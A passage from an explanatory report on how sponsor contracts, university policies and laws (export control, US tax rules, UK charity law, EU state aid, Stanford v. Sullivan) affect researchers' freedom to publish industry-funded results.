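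1. On 1 March the researcher sends the company her manuscript, which leaves out the recipe.
2. The company looks for confidential information. Under the original definition it would find none. Under the new one, the failure times are confidential because the laboratory developed them under the agreement. So are the graphs and the conclusion.
3. The company asks the university to delete all of this. The publication clause obliges the university to agree, and nothing worth publishing remains.
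4. The 30 days end on 31 March, but this does not release the results. The time limit applies to the company's review, while the duty of confidentiality continues for five years after the contract ends.

If the company never replied, its right to request deletions would lapse on 31 March, but the confidentiality article would still require the researcher to get written consent before disclosing the results.

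The standard exceptions to confidentiality would probably not let the researcher publish her results. The University of Texas System's *Confidentiality Clause Checklist for Sponsored Research Agreements and Clinical Trial Agreements* lists six, and says sponsors' drafts typically contain only two or three. She did not have the results before the project, get them from a third party or develop them independently of the project. They are not public, she cannot make them public without breaking the contract, and no law requires her to disclose them. An exception for information that nobody marked as confidential might release the results, but Youngers, in *Items to Consider for Certain Contract Clauses*, a guide for University of Texas staff, warns that it is hard to get a sponsor to agree to one.

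The university could argue that the parties must have meant something by "may publish the results", and a court might agree. But the university would face the same risk as UCSF did in Dong's case. Its argument would be weaker still if the publication clause began "Subject to the confidentiality provisions of this Agreement", as another clause collected by Law Insider does.

The University of Texas System suggests either deleting the reference to results from the confidentiality clause or adding a cross-reference to the right to publish. Youngers suggests the words "Subject to Institution's right to publish". The cross-reference works in the Texas model agreement because the publication clause there gives the sponsor no right to delete anything. It would not be enough in the example, where the right to publish is itself subject to the deletion of confidential information. The definition of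 confidential information has to change so that it no longer includes the results.

### Ending the study early

A sponsor with no right to block a paper may still be able to end the project before there is anything to publish. Steele and colleagues found that Coca-Cola could end a South Carolina study on 15 days' notice without giving a reason. Another contract required the Pennington Biomedical Research Center in Louisiana to stop work, return the company's data and "deliver to sponsor all work in progress, including incomplete work" if Coca-Cola ended the study early.

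The Louisiana contract also required both parties' written approval for any paper published before the final report, although it said the company would not be approving the content. This requirement would normally end with the report. But if Coca-Cola canceled the study, there might never be a final report, and the company could argue that the requirement still applied. Steele and colleagues found no evidence that Coca-Cola had used these powers to suppress results, but they had only five agreements and the emails that public bodies chose or were obliged to release.

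Kucirkova, Cherner and colleagues (2025) report in *Suggestions for guidance by academics who collaborate with digital companies* that companies sometimes withdraw from contracts without justification, or prolong data collection indefinitely in the hope of a better result. They base this on their own experience with educational technology companies, not on a count of cases. They recommend clauses that limit the length of data collection and prevent a company from ending an agreement to suppress unfavorable findings.

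Proving why a company ended a study would be hard, since the company can usually point to its budget or a change of strategy. A safer correction is to let the company stop paying for new work but not take away the existing work. The university keeps a copy of the data, and the right to publish continues after the contract ends. The UT System model also allows early termination only if both sides agree or if one side fails to remedy a serious breach within 60 days of receiving notice. The sponsor must still pay for expenses the university has already committed to, including salaries.

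### Naming the sponsor and revealing the contract

One of the Coca-Cola agreements allowed reports to name the company as the funder "if Sponsor so requests, and only if Sponsor requests". The term does not forbid publication, but journals commonly require authors to disclose their funding. To publish, a researcher who may not name the sponsor must break either the contract or the journal's rules. Steele and colleagues thought Coca-Cola probably expected disclosure, because the same agreement anticipated papers in peer-reviewed journals.

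Companies reasonably want to stop universities from using their names in advertising, and universities want the same protection. The UT System model agreement therefore restricts both sides' press statements but lets the university acknowledge the sponsor's support in academic publications without the sponsor's permission.

A contract may also forbid researchers from discussing its terms or the dispute it has caused. When the American Thyroid Association debated whether to send the company a letter asking it to release Dong's paper, her senior co-author stayed away, partly because the contract forbade him from discussing the paper. The members, who had not seen the study, narrowly voted against sending the letter.

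A second document can add restrictions missing from the main contract. Some of the trial protocols in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* only referred to a separate publication agreement. UIDP advises companies and researchers not to make side agreements about the timing, review or content of papers. For a similar reason, Texas staff delete any requirement that the university obtain separate confidentiality agreements from its investigators.

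Readers of a paper can usually see who funded it but not on what terms. Steele and colleagues recommend that journals require authors to attach the funding agreement.

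## University policies and the agreements they miss

Most American and Canadian research universities have written policies that limit how long a sponsor can delay a paper, usually to less than six months. According to *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA*, these policies allow delay only so that the sponsor can check for its own confidential information and prepare patent applications. A university's negotiators can point to such a policy when they refuse a sponsor the right to approve papers or to delay them for an open-ended period. But the policy helps only if the negotiators see the agreement, and professors sign some agreements themselves.

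### What the policies allow and refuse

Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969), which the faculty senate last revised in 2016, bars research that requires secrecy. A project counts as secret if any part of the contract cannot be published, if the sponsor may restrict publication for more than 90 days, or if the work depends so heavily on confidential data that a group member without access could not participate fully. Stanford refuses any contract that stops it from disclosing the results, the general nature of the work, the sponsor's identity or the existence of the contract. This would rule out the Coca-Cola term that let reports name the company only at the company's request.

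A company that has given Stanford researchers confidential information may read their manuscript to check that none of it appears. The company must then identify the specific sentences it believes disclose the information. It could not use this procedure to claim a laboratory's own findings as confidential, because it never supplied them.

Under the University of Toronto's *Publication Policy* (2007), a sponsor may delay a paper to protect intellectual property, normally for up to 90 days after it receives the manuscript and never for more than six months. The university accepts a sponsor's confidential information only if the project needs it and keeping it secret would not prevent publication of the results. A sponsor cannot delay a student's thesis unless the graduate school's regulations permit it.

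Some universities set tighter limits. Harvard University's *Policy on Publications* (2011) gives the sponsor 30 days to review a manuscript and allows one 30-day extension when necessary. The University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research* policy allows 60 days for review and 90 days for patents, but no more than 90 days in total. The 90-day period in Ohio's template would meet the limits at Stanford, Toronto and Oregon but not at Harvard. The Roundtable's 120 days would exceed the usual limit at all four, and the year-long delays anticipated in British guidance would exceed even Toronto's absolute maximum.

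The University of California Office of the President's *Academic Policy* (2011) sets no limit in days on publication delays. The university normally refuses a contract that gives the sponsor ownership of the results, the final decision on what to publish, or "an unreasonably long or unlimited delay period". UCSF's *Academic, Legal and Financial Policies of Contracts and Grants* repeats these three examples. Negotiators can adapt such a rule to an unusual project, but they have to judge what is unreasonable, and a sponsor can dispute that judgment more easily than a fixed limit.

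The University of California's rule against approval rights goes back at least to 1970. One of its campuses had accepted a study contract from the US Department of the Interior that required a government project officer to approve any publication. The department then refused to let the university release the results. The university's president wrote to the campus chancellors that such clauses were unacceptable unless there was a strong overriding reason for secrecy. Betty Dong still signed a similar clause at UCSF eighteen years later.

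MIT's *Research Policy and Research Support* (2024) also gives no number. MIT refuses restrictive clauses that would jeopardize its research environment, except in rare instances. According to *In the Public Interest* (Chan, Friedman and colleagues, 2002), the report of an MIT faculty committee, some sponsors wanted to review results for "sensitive" information, and MIT consistently refused. The word had no agreed definition, so a sponsor could have objected to almost anything.

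### Exceptions

All four of the universities with the fullest published rules let a senior official grant exceptions.

| University | Longest ordinary delay | Who may grant an exception | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | No number of days | Provost | Rare cases, approved before the project starts |
| Stanford University | 90 days; for multi-site clinical research, 24 months after all sites finish | Vice provost and dean of research | The researcher can publish within a defined period |
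| University of California | No number of days | Chancellors, vice presidents and the director of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | One of three listed circumstances |
| University of Toronto | Normally 90 days, at most six months | Vice-president for research | No censorship of results |

California allows exceptions in three circumstances. In the first, the sponsor wants to publish first but gives up that right after a reasonable interval. In the second, the sponsor is buying a product such as a manual or a film, so it is paying for the text itself. The third covers special circumstances that do not involve censorship, such as a foreign aid program in which the timing of a paper could affect the national interest. Staff who are unsure whether an exception applies must refuse the award or refer it to the president's office.

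At Stanford, a researcher who wants a longer publication delay must explain why, name who will have authority over publication, and identify the terms that guarantee publication within a set time "regardless of other considerations". An exception can therefore lengthen a delay but should not allow a veto on publication. Faculty may not put a student on the project if the delay could hold up a thesis.

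Chan and colleagues reported that MIT's provost had approved no restrictions on publication or access for any project between 1975 and 2002. MIT may have refused such restrictions, or researchers may have dropped restricted projects before anyone asked the provost. The record also leaves out informal understandings with sponsors, which worried the committee enough that it wanted a standing faculty committee to monitor them. The original committee had not had time to examine industry-sponsored research fully, but it was concerned about growing pressure on openness there.

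MIT still describes its exceptions for restricted material narrowly. MIT's *Working with International Staff and Students* requires the work to be both crucially important to MIT's educational mission and "demonstrably necessary for the national good". A company's commercial interest would not meet that test. The Stanford, California and Toronto policies do not require the university to publish the exceptions it grants, so outsiders cannot easily tell how common they are.

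The University of Nebraska lets a researcher agree to keep proprietary research confidential for a specified period in special circumstances, which the university determines. This treats publication as the researcher's own freedom to give up, and a scientist might reasonably delay publishing for a year in exchange for equipment or data that she could not get otherwise. But students and junior staff may also lose papers, and other scientists lose access to the results. Nebraska partly addresses the first problem by requiring written notice to students and support staff of any contract terms that affect them, including possible delays in publication.

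### How universities enforce the policy

Enforcement depends on the few people authorized to sign research contracts. Under the guidance on the University of Toronto's *Publication Policy*, the office of the vice-president for research negotiates and signs all research agreements and ensures that they follow the policy. At MIT, the director of Research Administration Services is the contracting officer. A company that has agreed on terms with a professor still needs a signature from someone responsible for checking those terms.

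The office's staff first read the documents, and they need to look beyond the contract because a restriction can appear elsewhere. Stanford University has a checklist for screening requests for proposals, award notices, nondisclosure agreements and any other documents related to sponsored research. Stanford also states its commitment to openness in its funding proposals, so the sponsor knows the university's position before drafting a contract.

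Staff then change the terms they cannot accept, and they can usually settle ordinary points themselves. At Dartmouth, for example, staff may accept a delay of up to 90 days for patenting without asking the university's review committee. If the sponsor insists on more than staff can accept, staff pass the request to the official or committee that can grant an exception. If no exception is granted, the university declines the award.

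A sponsor's main leverage is that it can take the project elsewhere. A researcher who could lose the money that pays for a student or a technician may press the university's negotiators to give way. The university as a whole has less to lose, since businesses fund only about 5% of American university research. The sponsor may also have chosen the researcher for skills, equipment or patients that it cannot easily find at another institution.

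A firm policy strengthens the university's position because a negotiator who has no power to accept a publication veto cannot be talked into one. Allowing exceptions weakens this somewhat, since a determined sponsor can ask for the official who can grant them. Universities also gain by adopting the same rules. If only some insist on freedom to publish, a sponsor can go to the others, and the strict ones lose money without making research any more open. The Toronto hospitals tried to solve this problem together after a dispute over a drug trial.

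### Olivieri, Apotex and the Toronto reform

In April 1993 Nancy Olivieri, a specialist in blood diseases at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, and her colleague Gideon Koren signed a contract with the drug company Apotex. They were to test deferiprone, a drug that removes the excess iron that builds up in patients who need regular blood transfusions. The contract gave Apotex control over the release of data during the trial and for one year afterward.

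A committee of inquiry for the Canadian Association of University Teachers found that this clause complied fully with University of Toronto policy. The association had supported Olivieri in the dispute, so its inquiry was not wholly independent, but the university's own documents support the finding. A marked-up draft of the university's *Publication Policy* (2007) shows the wording of the 1975 policy it replaced, which let a sponsor delay publication for up to 12 months after receiving the final report, either to protect its intellectual property or to publish the results first. In exceptional circumstances, the university's research board could extend the delay to 24 months.

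Olivieri signed two more contracts with Apotex in 1995. One was a consulting contract for a short safety trial at sites in other countries. Its confidentiality clause lasted three years after the work ended, which was longer than university policy allowed. The other covered a long-term study in Toronto and had no confidentiality clause.

In early 1996 Olivieri found signs in the long-term study that the drug could stop working in some patients. Apotex disputed the finding. When she moved to inform patients, as the hospital's research ethics board chair had directed her to do, the company ended both Toronto trials and threatened legal action if she told anyone about the risk. The inquiry concluded that Apotex had no contractual basis for its warnings about data from the long-term study, though nobody seems to have realized this at the time.

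When the case drew public attention in 1998, the university denied that its rules had permitted a clause like the one in the 1993 contract, but the inquiry found that they had. In 2001 the university and its affiliated hospitals announced they would no longer accept confidentiality clauses that could deter researchers from disclosing risks. Under principles they adopted that year, a sponsor could not suppress results, and researchers could generally submit a paper within six months of showing the findings to the sponsor, or within 12 months in exceptional cases.

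Contract managers at seven of the hospitals then checked 152 agreements signed between April and October 2001. None let a sponsor suppress or censor the final results, and 93% explicitly limited delays. Only 82% stated that researchers could disclose safety concerns, partly because one hospital's manager had assumed they could unless the contract forbade it. The hospitals assessed their own contracts, which were confidential, so outsiders could not easily check the figures. Some sponsors resisted and some negotiations dragged on, but sponsors refused to sign because of the new principles in only two cases. This suggests that the hospitals had more bargaining power than they had used, at least when they acted together.

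The hospitals and the university later tightened the rules. The University of Toronto's *Protection for Intellectual Freedom and Publication Rights* (2007) contains their joint terms for research contracts:

- Negotiators should try hard to limit a sponsor's delay to 60 days and may never accept more than four months.
- Researchers keep a copy of the data from their own site.
- Researchers can disclose results to patients, ethics boards and regulators when that is necessary to protect participants' health.
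- Contracts may not require binding arbitration over patient safety, since an arbitrator could side with the company and forbid a warning.

In May 2007 the university replaced its 1975 policy for research in every field. Apotex's 1993 clause would break the new policy because it lasted a year and because it could prevent a researcher from warning patients. The new policy may not cover the 1995 consulting contract. It applies to all university members who conduct research, but the only contracts it mentions are "agreements entered into by the University in respect of research", and a consulting contract is normally between the company and the professor.

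### Agreements the professor signs

Consulting is probably the largest gap in university policies. About a third of American life scientists at universities consult for companies, according to *Beyond financial conflicts of interest* (Mello, Murtagh and colleagues, 2018). In 2011, the researchers interviewed 118 administrators responsible for most US schools of medicine and public health. Of 112 institutions, 40 required professors to submit at least some consulting contracts for review. Another 39 would not review a contract even if the professor asked.

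Of the 73 institutions that read at least some consulting contracts, 47 checked who would own intellectual property, but only 17 (about 15% of all the institutions) checked for restrictions on publishing, and 14 for overly broad confidentiality terms. Only 28 (a quarter of all the institutions) could stop a professor from signing. These figures are old and cover only medicine and public health, so practice may differ now or in other departments.

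Many administrators considered consulting a private matter. Professors do it for themselves, and reviewing their contracts gives the university extra work and perhaps some responsibility for its advice. But Mello and colleagues warn that some contracts may require the company's approval for publications unrelated to the consulting, which can include university research. Fourteen institutions required or recommended a standard addendum to protect the university or the professor, which takes less work than reviewing every contract. Another 13 tried to persuade professors to turn the consulting into sponsored research, which the sponsored-programs office would review.

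Nondisclosure agreements cause a similar problem at an earlier stage. A company may ask a professor to sign one before it will describe a possible project. Toronto asks researchers to submit these agreements to its research office, and Stanford's checklist covers them, but neither university can review a form that a professor signs at a meeting and never submits. If the form defines confidential information broadly enough, it may later restrict her from publishing results that the research contract would let her publish. The visitor form that Mark Holodniy signed at Cetus similarly affected the ownership of an invention.

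Online terms are even easier to miss. A professor who opens an account for software or a database accepts the company's terms with a click, usually without negotiation. Toronto's list of agreements that researchers must submit includes confidentiality agreements, material and data transfer agreements, and sponsored research agreements, but not online terms. Stanford's checklist covers any document related to a sponsored project, which could include online terms if the project depends on them. But when no sponsor is paying, the office may have no reason to start a review.

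### Agreements that other offices handle

Other agreements do reach the university but may go to staff who are not looking for publication restrictions. A university may see little reason to check a gift for a publication clause, for example. But funding described as unrestricted may not be, as with Coca-Cola's grant in Toronto. Stanford bans concealing a sponsor's identity but exempts anonymous gifts, only if the donor does not ask for specified research. If the donor's conditions are unwritten, the university has no wording to remove.

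Staff may accept confidentiality terms for paid testing that they would refuse in a research contract, because they do not expect the work to lead to a paper. California's laboratories may do purely commercial tests only if satisfactory facilities do not exist elsewhere, and may do commercial tests on a controversial matter only if every party to the controversy asks. These limits make it harder for a company to buy a university test privately and publish it only if the result is favorable.

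Material transfer agreements are easier to catch because research offices commonly expect to see them. Toronto's office handles transfer agreements for both materials and data. A university is more likely to miss one when a researcher accepts the supplier's form directly, perhaps because the sample is free and the researcher wants to start the experiment.

The rules may also differ at affiliated institutions. MIT's approval requirement, as Chan and colleagues quoted it in 2002, excluded Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT manages and which does classified defense research. California's policy includes Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and lets its director grant exceptions. Hospitals often have their own contracting staff and policies. The Olivieri inquiry found that the Hospital for Sick Children did not have adequate policies to protect patients in clinical trials. A university rule may therefore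 not protect a professor whose trial contract is with a hospital, unless the two institutions have agreed on common terms, as they did in Toronto.

### One professor and three agreements

Suppose a computer science professor at Toronto studies how often AI systems give wrong answers to medical questions. A health software company offers to fund her laboratory and to hire her as a consultant. She also opens an account with an AI company to test its model. All three agreements contain the same sentence: "The researcher may not publish results without the company's written consent."

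She sends the sponsored research agreement to the university's research office. The staff replace the consent requirement with a right to review the manuscript and limit any delay for patents to 90 days. If the company insists on its original wording, the university declines the money, because the vice-president for research cannot grant an exception that would result in censorship. Suppose the company accepts these changes and the project goes ahead.

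The consulting contract is between the company and the professor, and consulting contracts are not on the research office's list. She reads it herself, notices mainly the fee, and signs. It defines "results" as any findings about medical software that she makes during the contract, including those from her university laboratory. When her paper is ready, the university's contract permits her to publish it, but the consulting contract still requires the company's consent, which gives the company the veto that the university had refused it. She could have prevented this by limiting the definition to work she does as a consultant and adding a sentence saying that the contract does not restrict her university research.

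The professor may click to accept the AI company's online terms without reading them, and nobody else at the university reads them. If she runs her tests and publishes the results without the company's consent, the company might sue her or close her account. The university's freedom-to-publish policy would not restore her access, so she could not repeat the tests if a journal's referees asked her to.

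## Laws that depend on freedom to publish

Several laws, including federal ones, treat research more favorably when the researchers are free to publish it. A university that gives a sponsor a veto over publication can lose that treatment, even if a vice provost has excused the professor from the university's own publication policy. These laws concern export licenses, taxes, charitable status and public subsidies, and they seldom forbid the veto itself.

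### US export control

The United States requires a license to export certain technology, and sharing that technology with a foreign national inside the country can count as an export. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover technology with civilian as well as military uses, and the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover weapons and related technical data. According to Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Overview* (2020), the State Department's controls also cover teaching a foreign national how to design a defense article, even orally.

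Many university laboratories depend on foreign students and could hardly work if these rules covered everything they discovered. Both sets of rules therefore leave out what they call fundamental research, and universities call this the fundamental research exclusion.

The Commerce version is section 734.8 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). It excludes technology and software that arise from fundamental research, provided the researchers intend to publish them. Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons". The researchers must be free to publish, but a company may still review a paper for either of two purposes:

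- to make sure that publication would not compromise patent rights, if the review delays the paper only temporarily
- to make sure that the paper does not inadvertently reveal proprietary information that the sponsor gave the researchers.

The university standard accepts the same two grounds. The rule does not specify how many days a temporary delay may last. A clause that makes the laboratory's own findings confidential fails the test, because those findings did not come from the sponsor.

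A review is harder to classify if the sponsor also offers general comments on the paper. The rule accepts reviews conducted "solely" for the two purposes, but researchers who can ignore the comments are still free to publish. The University of California draws the line at a sponsor that considers during its review whether to withhold the results.

The State Department's version, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.34* (2022), was still in force in February 2026. It is narrower because, unlike the Commerce rule, it covers only research at accredited US institutions of higher learning. It also withdraws the exclusion if the university or its researchers accept "other restrictions on publication", and it lists no acceptable reviews. In 2015 the two departments proposed comparable definitions of fundamental research, according to the Federal Register (2015). Commerce adopted its present wording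 in 2016, but the State Department kept the older approach.

The State Department treats fundamental research as a type of public-domain information. The SUNY Research Foundation's *Export Control Exclusions and Exceptions* warns that the exclusion for publicly available information may be void if the university or the investigator accepts prepublication review, whoever the sponsor is.

The words "or its researchers" also matter for agreements that never reach the sponsored-programs office. If a professor privately promises a company not to publish certain project results without its consent, the university may lose the exclusion for those results without knowing it.

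### When a sponsor gains an approval right

If the university loses the exclusion, the technology becomes subject to the export rules, and the university must work out whether those rules control it and whether sharing it with particular people requires a license. It is usually simplest to remove the right of approval before work starts. Otherwise the university has to restrict access to any controlled results and apply for licenses where it needs them. UT Martin's *Licenses and Exclusions* tells researchers to expect a wait of two to three months or more, during which they must curtail or modify the work. The government may refuse the license or attach conditions to it.

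Suppose a company pays an American university to improve a heat-resistant coating for turbine blades. A doctoral student on the project is a foreign citizen on a student visa. Assume that the Commerce Department requires a license to share this kind of coating technology with someone from her country.

1. The contract gives the company 30 days to review papers and up to 60 more for patents. It may delete only its own confidential information. The laboratory works out a better way to apply the coating, and the student can learn and use the method without a license, because the researchers are free to publish it.
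2. The company also sends the laboratory its secret recipe. The exclusion does not cover technology that someone releases to researchers so that they can do the research. The university therefore needs a license before it shows her the recipe, even though the publication clause is sound.
3. The company later obtains an amendment under which the university may not publish without its written consent. The new method now becomes subject to the export rules. Her colleagues may not share controlled details of it with her until the university has a license.
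4. The university persuades the company to give up the approval right. Once the restriction ends, the method qualifies for the exclusion again.

The second step shows why a good publication clause is not enough. Stanford's ban on projects that depend too heavily on confidential data addresses the same problem.

In 2000 Stanford News reported that arms-traffic rules had stopped a Chinese graduate student from continuing his work on basic spacecraft control algorithms, and had kept an Irish expert out of the room while American researchers attached equipment he had designed to a satellite. These restrictions resulted from the government's classification of spacecraft, not from a sponsor's publication clause, but a laboratory that loses the exclusion for controlled technology faces the same kind of restriction.

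### US tax rules

Many private universities and research institutes are exempt from US income tax as educational or scientific charities. To count as scientific, an organization must do its research in the public interest. Research for a company can meet this test even if the company will own the patents, but publication then becomes important.

The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976) treats sponsored research at a tax-exempt research organization as being in the public interest if the organization publishes the results during the project or reasonably soon afterward, waiting only to give the sponsor a fair opportunity to secure patents. The research is an unrelated business, one that does not serve the organization's exempt purpose, if the organization agrees not to publish because the sponsor wants to keep a process secret. The same applies if it delays publication because the sponsor has put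 off filing for patents to control when the results become public.

The ruling requires publication as promptly as is reasonably possible without endangering the sponsor's patent or copyright, but it sets no number of days. It assumes that the sponsor is "reasonably diligent" in seeking protection. A company that needs 60 days to prepare a patent application should have no difficulty meeting this standard. Waiting another year for experiments to support a broader patent is harder to justify, though the ruling does not address that situation directly. The published paper must also contain substantially all the results that would be useful to the interested public, so the information released with a patent is not enough by itself.

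Unpublished research can also satisfy the public-interest test if the organization makes the results, including any patents, available to everyone on a nondiscriminatory basis, or if it does the research for a federal, state or local government. The tax regulation lists other qualifying purposes, such as helping to educate university students in science. A university could therefore argue that a secret project served the public by training students, but that argument would be awkward if the secrecy kept a student from publishing her thesis.

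The ruling matters less to the tax bills of universities than to those of independent research institutes. Section 512 of the tax code separately excludes the research income of colleges, universities and hospitals from the tax on unrelated business income, though ordinary product testing does not count as research for this purpose. Independent institutes have no such blanket exclusion.

Whether research is an unrelated business still matters to universities because they often pay for laboratories with tax-exempt bonds. Investors accept lower interest on these bonds because the interest is free of federal income tax. In return, the law limits how much of the building private businesses can use, generally to 10% of the bond proceeds for state universities and 5% for private nonprofit ones. If a university exceeds the limit, the interest can become taxable, even for investors who bought the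 bonds years earlier.

A sponsored project can count as private business use of the building. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2007-47* (2007) describes two kinds of agreement that avoid this. Both are for basic research, which the IRS defines as original investigation to advance scientific knowledge without a specific commercial objective.

- Under the first, the sponsor pays a competitive price for any technology it uses, and the parties set that price only once the technology is available.
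- Under the second, the university decides what research to do and how to do it, and owns any resulting patents. The sponsor gets no more than a nonexclusive, royalty-free license.

Neither description mentions publication, so a sponsor's veto does not automatically break the bond rules, but it can matter indirectly. A private university loses its favorable treatment under these rules if it uses the building for an unrelated business, and the 1976 ruling treats research that a sponsor keeps secret as an unrelated business. Secrecy may also suggest that a project has a specific commercial objective. Only this second problem applies to a state university, because the rules treat it as a government body whether or not its activities are an unrelated business.

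Carnegie Mellon University tells its staff that no product testing is permitted in bond-financed facilities. A contract can therefore create a problem because of the building where the researcher works, and the contract staff may need to ask the finance office how the university paid for that building.

### Charity law in England and Wales

English and Welsh universities are charities, so the law requires them to work for the public benefit. The Charity Commission's *Research by Higher Education Institutions* draws on two court decisions, from 1965 and around 1980, to explain how this applies to research. Research is normally charitable only if its subject is useful, the university intends to disseminate the knowledge, and the work is done for the public benefit. A company may profit from the research, but only if its gain is incidental to the public benefit.

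The guidance is more specific about time than the American rules. In a sponsored collaboration, the university should agree to make the results public within the appropriate academic time, "normally within six months" of finishing the research or reaching a valuable result. A university may wait longer, but a longer delay needs a stronger justification. Letting the sponsor read a paper early also counts as a private benefit that the university has to justify, though the guidance accepts that this is routine.

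This makes the longer delays allowed elsewhere in British practice harder to justify. A university that agreed under a Lambert contract to delay publication by twelve months for patenting could still comply with charity law, but it would need a better reason than that the model contract allowed it.

British charity law is looser than the American tax ruling in other respects. Dissemination can mean filing a patent, teaching, or applying the results in a way that benefits the public, such as licensing them for a new medical treatment, whereas the IRS expects disclosure beyond the patent. A British university might therefore satisfy charity law without letting its researchers publish a paper on their results.

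A university can also do research that is not charitable. If a company commissions a specific piece of work and will not allow dissemination, the university must usually treat the work as fundraising. It may still count the work as charitable if it can show its own research interest in it. Substantial fundraising research should normally go through a separate trading company, which can donate its profits to the university. These rules are the legal background to Lambert Agreement 5, which does not permit academic publication.

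Enforcement depends mainly on the universities. According to the Charity Commission's *Educational charities must behave charitably* (2019), more than 100 higher education providers are exempt charities, which the commission does not regulate directly. The research guidance names the Higher Education Funding Council for England as the main regulator for most English universities, but that body closed in 2018 and the Office for Students took over. The legal principles come from the courts and did not change with the regulator. The commission says it would not normally reopen a particular contract unless it had good reason to think the trustees had failed in their duties. Universities can apply the principle themselves. For example, the University of Warwick's *Charities Act* page says it authorizes research contracts only if the work is for the public benefit and any private benefit is incidental.

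### EU state aid

European Union law restricts state aid, the subsidies that governments give to businesses. A publicly funded university could pass a subsidy on to a company by charging it too little for research or by giving away valuable results. The European Commission adopted its current framework for research aid in October 2022.

Under the framework, independent research and the wide, nonexclusive dissemination of results are generally not economic activities, so public funding for them is not state aid. Research on behalf of a company is an economic activity, and the university must make sure no aid passes through it to the company. CMS's *State aid for research and development and innovation*, a law firm's guide, adds that a research organization's funding can remain outside the rules altogether if its economic work is closely tied to its main work and uses no more than 20% of its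 yearly capacity.

Joint research has its own test. A company receives no indirect aid from the university if the collaboration meets any one of four conditions:

- The company pays the full cost of the project.
- The partners may widely disseminate results that do not give rise to intellectual property rights, and the university keeps all the rights arising from its own work.
- The partners divide the intellectual property rights in a way that reflects their work, contributions and interests.
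- The university receives a market price for any rights from its work that go to the company.

Only the second condition requires that the partners be able to disseminate anything, so a company that wants secrecy can satisfy the test by paying more. The framework prevents the company from getting secret research at public expense, but it does not give the researcher a right to publish.

The General Block Exemption Regulation, which lets governments grant some subsidies without asking the Commission first, gives companies a more direct incentive. It raises the share of a research project's costs that a government may cover by 15 percentage points if a company works with a research organization that bears at least 10% of the costs and has the right to publish its own results. The limit for a large company doing experimental development is usually 25%, so on €1 million of eligible costs, accepting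 the university's right to publish could raise the maximum subsidy from €250,000 to €400,000. Companies can also earn the increase in other ways, such as by sharing the project's results widely.

The regulation was due to expire at the end of 2026, and the Commission has been preparing a replacement. The Guild, an association of research universities, was still recommending changes on 28 October in its position paper *Universities call for smarter State aid rules to strengthen Europe’s innovation capacity* (2026). Universities drafting contracts for 2027 should check whether the publication condition still applies.

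### Stanford v. Sullivan

American courts have rarely considered whether a funder can control scientific publication. The best-known case involved the government. In 1989 the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of NIH, offered two contracts of about $1.5 million each for five years of research on an artificial heart. Philip Oyer, a heart surgeon at Stanford, applied, but the university objected to a confidentiality clause.

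The clause required researchers to give 45 days' notice before publishing preliminary findings. The government's contracting officer, who did not have to be a scientist, could block findings that might lead to erroneous conclusions and threaten public health, or that might have "adverse effects" on the agency. If the officer objected, the researcher could file a claim, which the same officer had 60 days to decide. After that, the researcher could only sue. When negotiations failed in 1990, the institute withdrew the contract and gave it to St. Louis University, which apparently did not object to the clause.

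Stanford sued and won in the US District Court for the District of Columbia (*Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan*, 1991). Judge Harold Greene held that the clause was a prior restraint, meaning a government power to stop speech before it happens. The First Amendment protects scientific speech as well as political speech, and courts allow prior restraints only in exceptional cases. The government conceded that it could not impose such a clause on scientists it did not fund, so the dispute was about whether funding the research made a difference.

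A few months earlier, in *Rust v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court had let the government stop federally funded family planning clinics from discussing abortion with patients. Greene gave two reasons why that decision did not settle Stanford's case. First, clinic staff could still discuss abortion outside the funded program, but the Stanford researchers could not discuss their preliminary findings even on their own time. Second, the Supreme Court had described universities as a traditional sphere of free expression, where vague or overbroad funding conditions are unacceptable. Greene found this clause far too vague because nobody could know in advance what would count as a validated finding or an adverse effect on the agency, so a prudent researcher would publish only what the officer approved.

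The first reason is open to question because the clause covered findings from the project, which the government had paid for. Greene answered that Oyer had worked on artificial hearts for almost twenty years, and that separating what he learned on the project from what he already knew would require an intolerable examination of his thoughts. The second reason does not depend on this distinction, but it leaves open whether a clearer and narrower clause would have been upheld.

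Greene ordered the government to award Stanford the contract without the approval requirement. Stanford had not challenged separate limits on disclosing proprietary information and patients' personal information, so the court did not rule on them.

The decision does not directly bind a private sponsor because the First Amendment restricts the government, not companies. A drug company could offer Stanford the same clause, and Stanford would have to rely on its own policy and its willingness to refuse the money. Greene wrote that even a temporary restraint conflicts with the First Amendment, but universities routinely accept temporary delays from companies. The ruling came from a trial court, so it does not bind other courts, though they may find its reasoning persuasive.

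### What the laws leave open

A publication restriction generally stays in force even if it breaks the conditions of these laws. A university might owe tax or need an export license because it accepted a veto, and the company could still sue the university or the researcher for publishing without consent. An official question-and-answer supplement in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), since superseded, described a similar situation for government grants. A paper that needed clearance from the Department of Energy was outside the Commerce Department's export rules, but publishing it in breach of the grant could still bring penalties under other laws.

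The company that asked for the publication restriction often faces few of the legal consequences. The university has to obtain the export license, and its bondholders may owe the tax. Under EU state aid rules, however, a company that receives unlawful aid may have to repay it with interest, so it has its own reason to make sure the contract complies.

The subject of the research matters too. Export rules give a university a strong argument against a company veto on publishing turbine coatings research, but probably none against a veto on a survey of what people eat, because the survey involves no controlled technology and a veto would create no export problem.

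Evaluators outside universities have less protection. A nonprofit evaluator can use the Commerce Department's research exclusion, but not the State Department's university exclusion unless it is an accredited institution. If it is tax-exempt as a scientific organization, the 1976 ruling gives it a reason to refuse paid research that it cannot publish. But if a company provides free access and no money, there may be no sponsor income to tax. The ruling does not apply to a for-profit evaluator. An individual who signs a secrecy agreement on her own behalf has no tax exemption to protect, and charity law does not require her to disseminate her findings.

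## How often clinical trial contracts restrict publication

A publication restriction usually stays in force even when the university loses a tax or export benefit because of it, so it matters how many contracts contain one. Most of the evidence comes from clinical trials. Every trial needs a protocol, a written plan that an ethics committee approves before any patient enrolls, and many protocols state who may publish the results. Contracts are usually confidential, but a researcher with access to a committee's files can read hundreds of protocols.

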